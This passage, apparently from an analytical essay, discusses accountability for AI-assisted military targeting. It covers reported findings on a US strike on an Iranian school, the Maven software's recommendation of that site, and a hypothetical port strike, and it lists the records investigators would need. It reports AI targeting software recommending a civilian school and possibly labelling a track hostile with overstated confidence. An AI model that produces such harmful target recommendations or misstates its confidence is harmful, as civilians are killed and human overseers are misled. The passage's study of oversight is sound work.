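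In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks there and at a second site, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Its report is not legally binding, and the US government rejected it. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, video and analysis of the munitions. Such evidence can show what a missile hit without showing what the people who approved the strike saw.

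The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late October. An official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, said that independent findings reached Central Command in April and that the failures went back years and involved several layers. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Erfan (2026) writes that officials described outdated imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. The missed note closely resembles the hidden warning at the port.

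David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had recommended the site. Both accounts could be true. Even if Petraeus is right, a person who approved a target from a long list with the note missing could easily take the blame for years of poor record-keeping. Crootof blames the Pentagon as an institution, which fits the reported findings better than blaming that person or the software.

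Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A pause at the port could be quite limited. The commander could let the drones keep searching but lock their strike function until somebody had worked out why track 64 looked hostile.

### What an inquiry needs to see

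To judge the port case fairly, investigators would need at least these records:

- a recording of the operator's screen, including which panels were open and which warnings the software had hidden
- the time each request spent on the screen, and what else was waiting
- the exact approval, the login behind it and the delegation that gave the operator authority
- each drone's position, sensor data and actions, and every message it received
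- a working copy of the software that ran, with its rules and settings
- the order that set the team size, and any trial results or complaints about it

The screen recording is easy to overlook, but sensor data alone may not establish what the operator could see. The flight recorders of Air France 447 had not stored the airspeed displayed on the side of the pilot who was flying, so investigators could not be certain what that pilot had seen. At the port, the sensor data would show that radar and camera disagreed, but not whether the operator could have known it.

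Clocks need checking too. Suppose the operator pressed stop at 14:03:07 by the console's clock, and the drone logged its strike at 14:03:06. The stop appears to have come too late. But if the drone's clock was three seconds behind the console's, the strike happened at 14:03:09, two seconds after the operator pressed stop.

Engineers need a working copy of the software that was running at the time, so they can replay the video of track 64 and see whether the software labels it hostile again. A version number is not enough if developers retrain the software every week and overwrite the old copy. To find out whether the software overstated its confidence, engineers also need months of earlier requests and the true identity of each aircraft, because one wrong label at 96 percent does not show this. The unencrypted data in the Zaporizhzhia drone included terrain images and the types of target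 it could recognise, which help explain how the drone worked but do not identify who sent it or what that person knew.

The Pentagon's ethical principles call for AI with traceable methods and documentation, but they don't require anyone to keep a record of what the operator saw on screen. The Senate committee's draft would have gone further by requiring records of how weapons chose their targets, but those records would not show how many other requests the operator was handling. The port's unit should not hold the only copy of its records, since its commander may be under investigation.
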